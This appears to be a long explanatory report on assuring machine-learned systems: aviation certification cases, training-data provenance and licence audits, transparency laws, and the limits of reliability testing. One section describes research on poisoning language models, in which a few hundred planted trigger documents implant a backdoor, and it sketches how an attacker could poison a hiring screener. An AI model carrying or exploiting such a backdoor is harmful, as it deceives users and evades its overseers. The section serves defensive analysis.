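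Engineers can also write some requirements as properties of the network's output. Cofer describes an analysis that used Marabou, a tool that checks such properties mathematically, on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Tracing weights would never have revealed this failure, and Marabou could detect it only because someone had written down what the network should do in that situation.

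The screener's vendor could borrow much of this method. Its statement of intended use already gives a rough domain of CVs in English for warehouse and crane jobs in Ireland. Its data requirements could cover two-column CVs, career breaks and crane licences issued abroad. The vendor could also require that a score stay the same if only the applicant's name changes. But it would still have no agreed specification for its highest-level requirement, to find promising applicants, whereas a runway sign has one correct reading.

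Pilots have reason to ask whether learning assurance is an adequate substitute. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that AI on aircraft must meet the same standards as any other system, and that black boxes whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable. Taken literally, this would rule out neural networks at level C and above, because they can't meet DO-178C's objectives for tracing low-level requirements. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that using AI cannot lower safety expectations and that manufacturers must provide additional evidence. That is a reasonable aim, but aviation has decades of experience with software developed under DO-178C and very little with software developed under learning assurance.

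### The cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot. The company implemented it with a compact neural network instead of an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose an easy case, a level D function where the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

The FAA had no rules for learned components, so it used an "issue paper", a document in which it settles with an applicant how to show compliance on a novel point. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what Collins submitted:

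- the network's design, intended use and operational design domain;
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings;
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and did what an advisory function should.

The FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements. The approved issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network had to meet the usual requirements even though it was only a small part of a larger piece of software.

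Ford of Collins, quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, sees no need to reinvent assurance. He says the company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. This approach is easier to defend for a cruise-level adviser than for most learned systems. A conventional algorithm can do the same job, so engineers can calculate the right answer for any inputs they choose and compare the network's answer with it. Cofer thinks developers may be able to show that a system has no unintended functions in cases like this, where machine learning only saves memory or computing time.

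But Level D did not require Collins to show this. The published account, which Cofer co-wrote, also omits the network's size and error rate, so outsiders can see what kinds of evidence the FAA accepted but can't judge how good the network is. The case shows that a learned component can get through the existing process when a wrong answer has only minor consequences. It is weak evidence that a component could get through if a pilot couldn't easily check or ignore its output.

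### The runway sign classifier

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) attempted the harder step to level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* describes their system, which finds and reads airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. A version that only displays the signs to the pilot would be level D. The team built a version that could warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft was about to pass a holding-position sign without permission, which they put at level C. A version for fully autonomous taxiing would be level A or B.

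The team wrote down which images the data had to include: three American airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for the camera's distance, height and sideways offset. They tagged each image with the requirements it met, and a tool linked images and requirements in both directions and counted the images for each requirement. This extends traceability to the data and makes some gaps easy to see. For example, the times of day are dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk, so no requirement calls for images taken at night.

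Other gaps are harder to spot. The requirements call for each of the 20 listed values, but not for their 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations. A dataset could therefore meet every requirement without showing Boston in snow at dusk. A handful of images could cover all 20 values, much as one input can cover all the code of a network. The team examined how the images were distributed, which helps, but an auditor should also ask about combinations.

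Tagging images does not make the weights traceable, so the team used two networks and a conventional program that compares their outputs. One developer built a 19-layer network in MATLAB and trained it on images from the FlightGear simulator. Another built a 50-layer network in Python and trained it on images from the X-Plane simulator. If the networks' readings of a sign differ, or their estimates of its location differ too much, the system marks its output as invalid.

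To compare positions, the program divides the area where the two networks' boxes overlap by the total area they cover. The team set the minimum at 0.32, so two boxes of the same size that overlap by half pass with a score of 0.33. The team chose this limit to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, not to keep dangerous errors below some rate. They also made an error in their statistics, reporting a standard deviation of 0.54 for these scores when the curve they fitted implies about 0.15.

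The team then went through 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They report meeting 14 directly and covering 4 by testing the trained networks instead of the installed code. They justify the other 5 by the two-network design. Neural networks break four of these: identifying low-level requirements that don't come from higher ones, tracing low-level requirements upwards, covering them with tests, and achieving statement coverage. The fifth concerns how data and control pass between software components. The team notes in a table that traditional methods could satisfy it, but that this work was outside the study.

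The argument for the four therefore depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. Using different developers, designs and simulators makes shared mistakes less likely. However, both datasets consist of simulated images, and both follow the same data requirements, which may leave both networks unprepared for night-time. One network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test images, but nobody measured how often both would misread the same real sign. The team also left out the camera and did not test the networks on aircraft hardware, so the comparison between trained and installed networks in step 6 remains to be done.

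The team rates each network at level D and the combined system at level C. This may be a problem in Europe, where, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a learned component does not get a lower level simply because it is part of a larger system. Having two different networks check each other is a better reason for a lower level, but the team reports no regulator's decision on that argument, so "certifiable" in the paper's title is a prediction.

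### Levels A and B and the unfinished standard

EASA will at first accept only learned components below level B that use offline supervised learning, which means they are trained on labelled examples before the system enters service. This excludes the functions where failure would be most dangerous, such as a network that taxis an airliner by itself.

EASA's policy is on the way to becoming law. The AI Act leaves aircraft to aviation rules, and on 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for those rules, NPA 2025-07, which contains general requirements for trustworthy AI. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third guidance paper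 for comment. The draft extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present.

The committee founded in 2019 is writing the detailed standard. It belongs to two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, so the standard has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. The first issue will cover only supervised learning, with no learning in service and nothing above level C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. Manufacturers therefore can't use it for components that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. The first ballot brought in about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft, with publication now planned for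 31 December 2026.

Cofer would draw the boundary differently. He thinks a small network with a few numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum, could qualify even at level A, because developers could rule out unintended behaviour through mathematical proof or extremely dense testing. He does not think this is possible yet for complex networks, such as those that process images. His approach has the advantage that it accounts for how thoroughly a particular network can be checked, whereas a limit based only on the level treats a network with five inputs the same as one with a million pixels. But the burden of proof would be very heavy at level A, and regulators with almost no experience of these systems have good reason to start at lower levels.

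Researchers are already working on the excluded levels. In July 2026, the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study by GE researchers of a learned system at level A. A month earlier, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report on research from 2021 to 2024, still described uncertainty about how to certify airborne AI confidently.

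### Judging the process or the finished model

The FAA has a more basic objection to ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the draft focuses on how developers make a model and pays too little attention to evaluating the model they install. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

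| Characteristic | Meaning | What an applicant might ask about a cruise-level adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Is the suggestion within 500 feet of the conventional algorithm's? |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What does it suggest if someone enters an impossible weight? |
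| Expected error | The statistical error in use | How far off is it, on average, on new flights? |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the output is | How sure can the applicant be of that average? |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Can one degree of temperature move the suggestion by 4,000 feet? |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Do the data include heavy aircraft in very cold air? |

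The difference partly reflects how the two regulators work. EASA wants general guidance in place before it approves applications, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects like Collins's and write general rules later. But the FAA's objection is sound regardless. The tumour-detection experiments showed that just reordering the training examples can change how well a model performs. Records of a careful process would look almost identical for a good model and a worse one, so somebody has to measure the performance of the model that will fly.

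The committee would dispute the FAA's description. In the committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE call their approach performance-based and say it sets requirements at system level. They state that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and argue that controlling development limits the errors and unintended behaviour that could reach the aircraft.

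A stronger argument for process evidence is that measurements of a finished model are hard to trust without it. If a developer accidentally trains a network on some of its test images, the network will score too well, and an assessor can't tell this from the score. The assessor needs records of how the developer divided the data. The FAA's sixth characteristic, data completeness, also requires an assessor to look beyond the model at the data used to build it. EASA similarly says that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Testers can also try only a tiny fraction of the possible camera images, so they need some other reason to believe that the model will handle the rest acceptably.

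An assessor therefore needs both kinds of evidence, but the runway sign classifier has mostly one. Its developers can document that they used separate people, tools and datasets, but they have no measurements from the installed system. If the FAA and EASA don't agree on a common approach, manufacturers may have to go through certification twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for companies that would pay for this, warn that the cost would probably keep machine learning off aircraft.

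## Documenting where the data came from and who answers for it

A learned system gets its behaviour from its training data, so an assessor needs a record of that data as exact as the one programmers keep of their source code. If a court asks in 2029 why the screener marks down applicants with career breaks, the vendor has to produce the applications it trained the model on, show that they are the ones it used, and explain how it chose them.

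### The record for one dataset

A record for the screener's training data might look like this. The details are hypothetical.

| Entry | What the vendor writes |
|---|---|
| Source | 400,000 applications from the recruitment software of six Irish logistics firms |
| Legal basis and licence | The firms' contracts with the vendor, and the ground in data protection law for reusing CVs that people sent in to get a job |
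| Collection dates | January 2019 to June 2025 |
| Labelling | 41 recruiters decided whom to advance; pairs of them judged the same 1,000 applications and agreed on 85% |
| Filtering | The vendor removed 23,000 CVs in other languages and 9,000 that its file converter could not read |
| Known gaps | Few applicants over 60, almost no foreign crane licences, and no information on how rejected applicants would have done in the job |
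| Version | A cryptographic hash of the exact files, and the training run that used them |

The filtering entry is easy to neglect. If the converter failed on 9,000 two-column CVs and the vendor dropped them before dividing the data, those applicants are missing from both the training and test examples. The screener's accuracy figure doesn't cover them, and nobody can tell this from the figure.

If each recruiter advances 20% of applications, 85% agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Two recruiters who picked their 20% at random would still agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of applications. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is therefore (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. If recruiters agree with each other 85% of the time, and the vendor advertises a screener that matches their decisions 95% of the time on new applications,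 an assessor should suspect that test examples got into the training data.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Changing one letter in one CV in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. The training software should compute the file's hash when a run starts and store it with the settings and a hash of the finished weights. If an employee enters the file's hash by hand a month later, it shows only that the company had the file, not that the model was trained on it.

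If an applicant has her CV erased under data protection law, the vendor can no longer reproduce the hash of the full dataset. It can prepare for this by hashing each application separately and then hashing the list of those hashes, so that it can still verify the remaining applications.

### Datasheets and bills of materials

Such a record is usually written as a datasheet, a format proposed by Gebru and colleagues. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) says that a datasheet covers a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. It can include judgements, such as why the vendor considers six logistics firms representative of the trade.

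Datasheets work less well for bundles of datasets. The Flan Collection, which developers use to train language models to follow instructions, contains 450 datasets, and nobody is likely to read 450 datasheets and combine them correctly. Mahari and colleagues built a tool that instead generates a "data provenance card", a structured file of sources, licences, creators and languages. Developers can search these cards and join them when they merge datasets.

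A bill of materials for AI applies the same idea to the whole product. It is a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets and software libraries, with their versions, suppliers and often hashes. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats companies already used for ordinary software, now have fields for models and datasets. If a dataset turns out to contain stolen CVs, a company can search its bills of materials for every product that used the dataset.

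But a bill of materials can't list components that a supplier keeps secret. For a screener built on another company's language model, it may list only the model's name and version. It also has little room to explain the data, so a complete list could include a dataset of recruiters' decisions without showing that the recruiters disliked career breaks. A datasheet could record that, but it is usually a separate document, and its format doesn't tie it to a particular trained model. The vendor therefore needs both documents, plus the hash that connects them to the weights.

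### Lawful, suitable and intact

People often use "good data" to cover three different duties. The data must have a **lawful origin**, they must be **fit for the intended use**, and they must have **integrity**, meaning nobody has tampered with them. Data can meet one of these and fail another. Office workers' CVs may be lawful to use but useless for judging crane operators. A scraped copy of every Irish warehouse worker's online profile might suit the purpose but be illegal. A lawful, suitable dataset is still dangerous if a disgruntled employee has changed the labels.

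Suppose the vendor fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model, which means it continues the training on its own examples, and an employer then adds its own hiring records. Each of them answers for a different part:

| | Lawful origin | Fitness for hiring | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the general-purpose model | The web pages, books and licensed material it trained on | Must describe the model's abilities and limits, but not prove it suitable for hiring | Its training data and the weights it releases |
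| Vendor | The applications it used for fine-tuning | The whole screener, including weaknesses it inherited from the model | Its own data, and checking that it received the genuine weights |
| Employer | The records it adds | Whether those records are relevant and representative | Who can edit its records |

The vendor has the hardest duty, because it answers for the fitness of a system whose original training data it has probably never seen. It can't inspect those data for bias against older workers, so it has to test the finished screener and use its contracts to get what information it can. The employer mainly answers for its own records if the screener only looks them up while the weights stay fixed. If the employer retrains the screener on those records, it may take over the vendor's duties as provider.

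### An audit of dataset licences

A vendor that takes extra training data from the internet usually relies on the licence shown on the download page. Mahari and colleagues checked how reliable those licences are. With the help of legal experts, they examined 44 popular collections for fine-tuning language models, containing 1,858 text datasets. They looked for the licence each dataset's creators had given it and compared it with the licence shown on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

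The sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets, but the auditors searched for themselves and found licences for all but about 30%. They also judged the sites too permissive in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These error rates overlap with the omissions because they include datasets that had a restrictive licence but were listed without one.

For a vendor, the more useful figure is how often a label that permits commercial use is wrong, which can be calculated from the audit's counts. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The auditors confirmed this for 176, found no licence for 164, and found that the other 122 allowed only non-commercial or academic use. So about a quarter of the labels were wrong, and another third had no licence that the auditors could find to support them. On GitHub, 58 of 519 such labels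 (11%) were wrong.

Some of these findings depend on the auditors' debatable choice to treat OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms may not bind people who got the outputs from someone else. The audit also dates from 2023, and the sites may have improved since. It attributes many of the errors to contributors mistaking the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data, and that explanation is probably still relevant.

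Even a correct licence may not settle whether the data are lawful to use. Dataset creators often download and compile text that other people wrote, and they can't license rights they don't own. The vendor has to trace the text to its original source, which can be very difficult if the data have been repackaged several times.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker can corrupt a model by planting documents in its training data. The AI Act's cybersecurity requirements explicitly mention this attack, known as data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models safer because they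 have larger training sets.

Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack worked if the model wrote gibberish after seeing the trigger but behaved normally without it. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

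The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught a model to answer harmful requests followed by a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than the number of clean ones. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

The experiments don't show that 250 documents could make a screener favour certain applicants. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the largest model in the study was small by current standards. An attacker would also need to control both the text of the CVs, which applicants write, and the labels, which come from recruiters' decisions about who advances. A staffing agency with a friend among the recruiters could do this by putting the same odd phrase into its clients' CVs and having the friend advance them. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss the problem, because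 hardly any test CVs would contain the phrase.

Spot checks are unlikely to catch so few examples. If a million records include 250 poisoned ones, an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has only about a 22% chance of seeing one. A hash doesn't help either if the attacker altered the data before the vendor hashed it, since the hash will match the poisoned version. The vendor also needs to record who could write to each source, and look for phrases or recruiters that predict success suspiciously well.

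### What developers disclose

The screener's vendor depends on what the maker of the underlying general-purpose model reveals about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the main survey of such disclosure, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Twenty of these concern data, including the five largest sources of licensed material, the pay of data workers, and whether any third party has direct access to the data. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies revealed least about.

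The fall partly reflects changes to the survey. Stanford CRFM's website for the survey, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. They also added four companies, which averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. The survey also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores, which matters a great deal to anyone relying on published test results.

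The EU has required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025, even if they release the model under an open-source licence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, makers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, and must state and justify any gaps they can't fill. The Commission supplies a template, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the template requires less detail about licensed data. Open Future, which had proposed its own version, wanted precise figures on the size and composition of datasets. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission's template for accepting broad ranges instead.

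Compliance was slow until the Commission could impose fines. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries. Enforcement began on 2 August, and five days later the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, in AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), described what it had found:

- No company had listed the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them.
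- Most companies mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could check whether a particular page was in it.
- Some wording left it unclear whether a company had done anything. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content.
- Many summaries were very hard to find.

By December, the lab had found 80 summaries and was still looking for those of 46 other models. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades 64 of the 80 for transparency and usefulness. One summary from Pleias, a small French developer, got A+ on both. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got D+ for usefulness. These are the lab's own grades, and a summary it couldn't find may exist or may not be due yet. The missing summaries include those for four IBM models, although IBM scored highest in the transparency index. A company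 can evidently be very open and still not publish the document the law requires, or not publish it where people can find it.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that regulators asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and that they contacted developers who had not published a summary. Fines can reach 3% of annual turnover.

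California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text or images) to publish a summary of their training data covering 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether the data contain personal information, and when the developer collected the data. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law covers systems released since 2022 and does not exempt small companies.

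It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, which can include fine-tuning it. The law firm Goodwin (2026) therefore advises companies that materially modify other firms' models to check whether they are covered. Our vendor would probably not be covered if its screener produces only a score, because a score is hardly synthetic content. If the screener also wrote a paragraph about each candidate, it would be less clear whether the vendor is covered.

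Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law does not define the "high-level" summary it requires and contains no compliance mechanism, though the state may be able to enforce it through its general unfair competition law. Developers have taken advantage of the vagueness. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic stopped well short of describing particular datasets. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, partners' data and information from users.

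Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that data transparency rules often miss their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The first year of summaries supports this argument, since a vendor could read every one from the largest developers without learning whether the data suit a hiring system. The vendor would do better to write its own questions into the purchase contract while it can still choose another supplier.

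### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Developers object that their choice of data is one of their main competitive advantages. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. It also claims that the law is too vague, that it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, and that forcing companies to disclose trade secrets amounts to taking their property. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that companies should not decide what the public may know about their systems.

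A federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI in March 2026. According to Popular AI, the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The state's position is awkward because more general summaries weaken the trade-secret objection but are also less useful for comparing systems or looking for sources of bias, which is the state's reason for requiring them.

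The screener's training data consist of other people's CVs, so privacy is a good reason not to publish them. But privacy hardly justifies withholding the collection dates, the number of recruiters or the filtering rules, which do not identify any applicant. A confidential audit could cover the CVs.

The security objection to publishing a list of sources is that it shows attackers where to plant documents. The poisoning experiments support this somewhat, since an attacker may need to plant only a few hundred. But attackers can already guess that developers use Wikipedia and Common Crawl, and secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing that a source has been compromised. The objection is strongest for small, obscure sources that anyone can edit. A developer could describe those in general terms to the public and name them to regulators and customers who build high-impact systems.

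### Tracing an output back to its data

Suppose the rejected applicant asks which past applications caused her low score. Even a perfect record of the dataset wouldn't be enough to answer her, because every example affected the weights a little.

Influence functions are a mathematical method for estimating how a model would change if its developer left out one training example. Training aims for the weights θ at which the average error is lowest. Leaving out one of n examples moves that lowest point by approximately

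Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g

where g shows how the error on that example changes as each weight changes, and H describes how sharply the average error curves around its lowest point. Engineers can then calculate how much this shift in the weights would change the applicant's score, and repeat the calculation for other examples to find the most influential ones.

For example, a model's only weight might be the average of ten numbers, with the error for each number measured as half its squared distance from the weight, so that H is 1. If the average is 30 and one of the numbers is 75, then g is 30 − 75 = −45. The formula predicts that leaving out the 75 will change the average by −4.5, to 25.5, which is close to the correct answer of 25.

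For a neural network, the estimate is much less reliable. With a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so engineers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a lowest point and that retraining would end up nearby. Training often stops before that, and retraining can produce a noticeably different model, as in the tumour-detection experiments. An investigator can use influence scores to decide which applications to look at, but the scores would be weak evidence in court.

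Text matching is simpler. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for passages that appear word for word in a model's output. The tool needs the complete training data, so outsiders can't use it on models whose makers keep the data secret.

Small changes to the text can defeat OLMoTrace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes preliminary tests on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than that method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each renamed variable breaks a long match into short fragments, which many unrelated files also contain.

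A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from that document, since the same words may appear in thousands of others. Our applicant has no text to match, because the screener gave her only a number.

If the screener is small enough to retrain cheaply, the vendor can test more directly whether the decisions of one recruiter or firm affected a rejected applicant's score. It can retrain the screener several times without any of those decisions and several times with the full dataset, changing the order of the examples each time. If her score is higher without those decisions, by more than it varies between runs on the same data, they probably contributed to her rejection. The vendor can't do this for the general-purpose model the screener is built on, because it has neither the training data nor the money to repeat the training.

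## Testing and verifying what the model does

Good records show what went into a model, but not how often it is wrong. To measure that, testers have to run it on inputs whose correct answers they know, then work out how much the results prove. Even a perfect result proves less than most people expect, whether or not the software is learned.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose testers try a system n times and it never fails. If the trials are independent and the chance of failure on each is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want the largest p that could still have produced a clean run with a probability of 5%:

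(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test run in twenty would finish without a failure. The test can't show whether the true rate is well below the bound, or even zero.

| Claim to support | Failure-free testing needed |
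|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 trials | 300 trials |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 trials |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | 3 million trials |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 4,700 trials to support the claim of one failure in 1,000.

The employer could use this rule on its screener by having recruiters recheck 300 rejections chosen at random. If they find no mistakes, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of rejections are wrong, which still allows up to 800 wrong rejections a year. To bring that figure down to 80, the recruiters would have to recheck 3,000 rejections without finding a mistake. They would probably find some even if the screener were excellent. The recruiters in the vendor's dataset agreed with each other on only 85%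 of applications, so some of the "mistakes" would be differences of opinion.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

The best-known reliability target in aviation is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that a system that barely met this target would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many such systems, so the target is not excessive. The target formally excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini consider this exemption unreasonable when everything else has to meet a numerical target.

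In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long such testing would take. They assumed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The average wait for the first failure would be 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

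They also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs, tracking the falling failure rate, and extrapolating from it. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

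Another approach is to ask what someone with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini show that, under one mathematical model of having no opinion, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours and about a 1% chance of failing within the next ten. An observer must see a billion hours of failure-free operation before expecting, with even odds, a billion more.

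Systems that receive inputs infrequently are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the average wait for a failure drops from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. The screener could be tested this way, because a computer could score a year's applications in a short time. The obstacle is finding out which scores are right, since somebody has to judge each application.

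Using two systems that check each other helps less than their individual error rates suggest. Suppose two networks, like those in the runway sign classifier, each misread one sign in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same sign once in a million. But if 1% of signs are hard to read, and each network misreads a random tenth of those and no others, each still fails on one sign in 1,000, while both fail together on one in 10,000, 100 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written programs found this kind of dependence. Using several versions made systems more reliable, but much less so than if their failures had been independent.

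### What the structure of a program adds

These calculations apply to software however it was made, so an airliner's conventional flight controls can't pass a billion-hour test either. But the structure of conventional code can provide further evidence. The landing gear warning depends on three yes-or-no conditions, which have only eight combinations. If a reviewer can see that the code uses nothing else, testers can try all eight and know whether its logic is right on every flight, which a billion hours of flying wouldn't prove. Larger programs have too many combinations to try, but reviewers can divide the code into parts and use structural coverage to find any that the tests missed.

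A neural network's code gives testers almost nothing to divide up, so they rely more on counting trials. But this disadvantage is easy to exaggerate. Even for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini doubt that evidence about structure and process can make up for the limits of testing. If a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, far below the confidence that a target of one in a billion requires. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining this record with a long failure-free test increases confidence, but not dramatically.

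It would therefore be unfair to reject a learned component just because nobody can show statistically that it meets 10⁻⁹, since nobody can show that for the conventional program it replaces either. It is fairer to compare the other reasons for trusting each of them, and there are usually more of these for the conventional program.

### Three assumptions that learned systems break

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions match conditions of use, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions can fail for conventional software, but they fail more easily for learned systems.

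**Independent trials.** Suppose testers show a sign reader 3,000 video frames from ten taxi runs. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a network that reads one correctly will probably read the next hundred correctly too. The test is closer to ten trials than to 3,000, and ten clean runs show only that the network fails on fewer than about 26% of runs. Similarly, if 3,000 CVs from one staffing agency all use the same template, the vendor may learn very little from them about how the screener handles other layouts.

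**Matching conditions.** Suppose the sign reader fails on one clear image in 10,000 and one foggy image in 100. If 2% of the test images show fog, it fails on about 3 images in 10,000. At an airport where 20% of images show fog, it fails on about 21 in 10,000. The vendor could truthfully report a failure rate below one in 1,000 on its test, but the same network would fail at about twice that rate at the airport.

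*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, states that any performance guarantee requires inputs in use to follow the same distribution as those identified during development. This is hard to ensure for the screener, because applicants adapt their CVs to it. Once a careers website publishes the phrases that score well, applicants will use them, and last year's test will no longer represent the CVs being submitted.

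Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so engineers need a long run without failures to gain confidence in the repaired version. An engineer who changes one line can at least check which other parts of the program use it. But if a vendor retrains a model that reads signs on more foggy images, every weight may change, and the new version may misread clear images that the old one read correctly. Failure-free trials of the old version are therefore no longer direct evidence that the new one is reliable.

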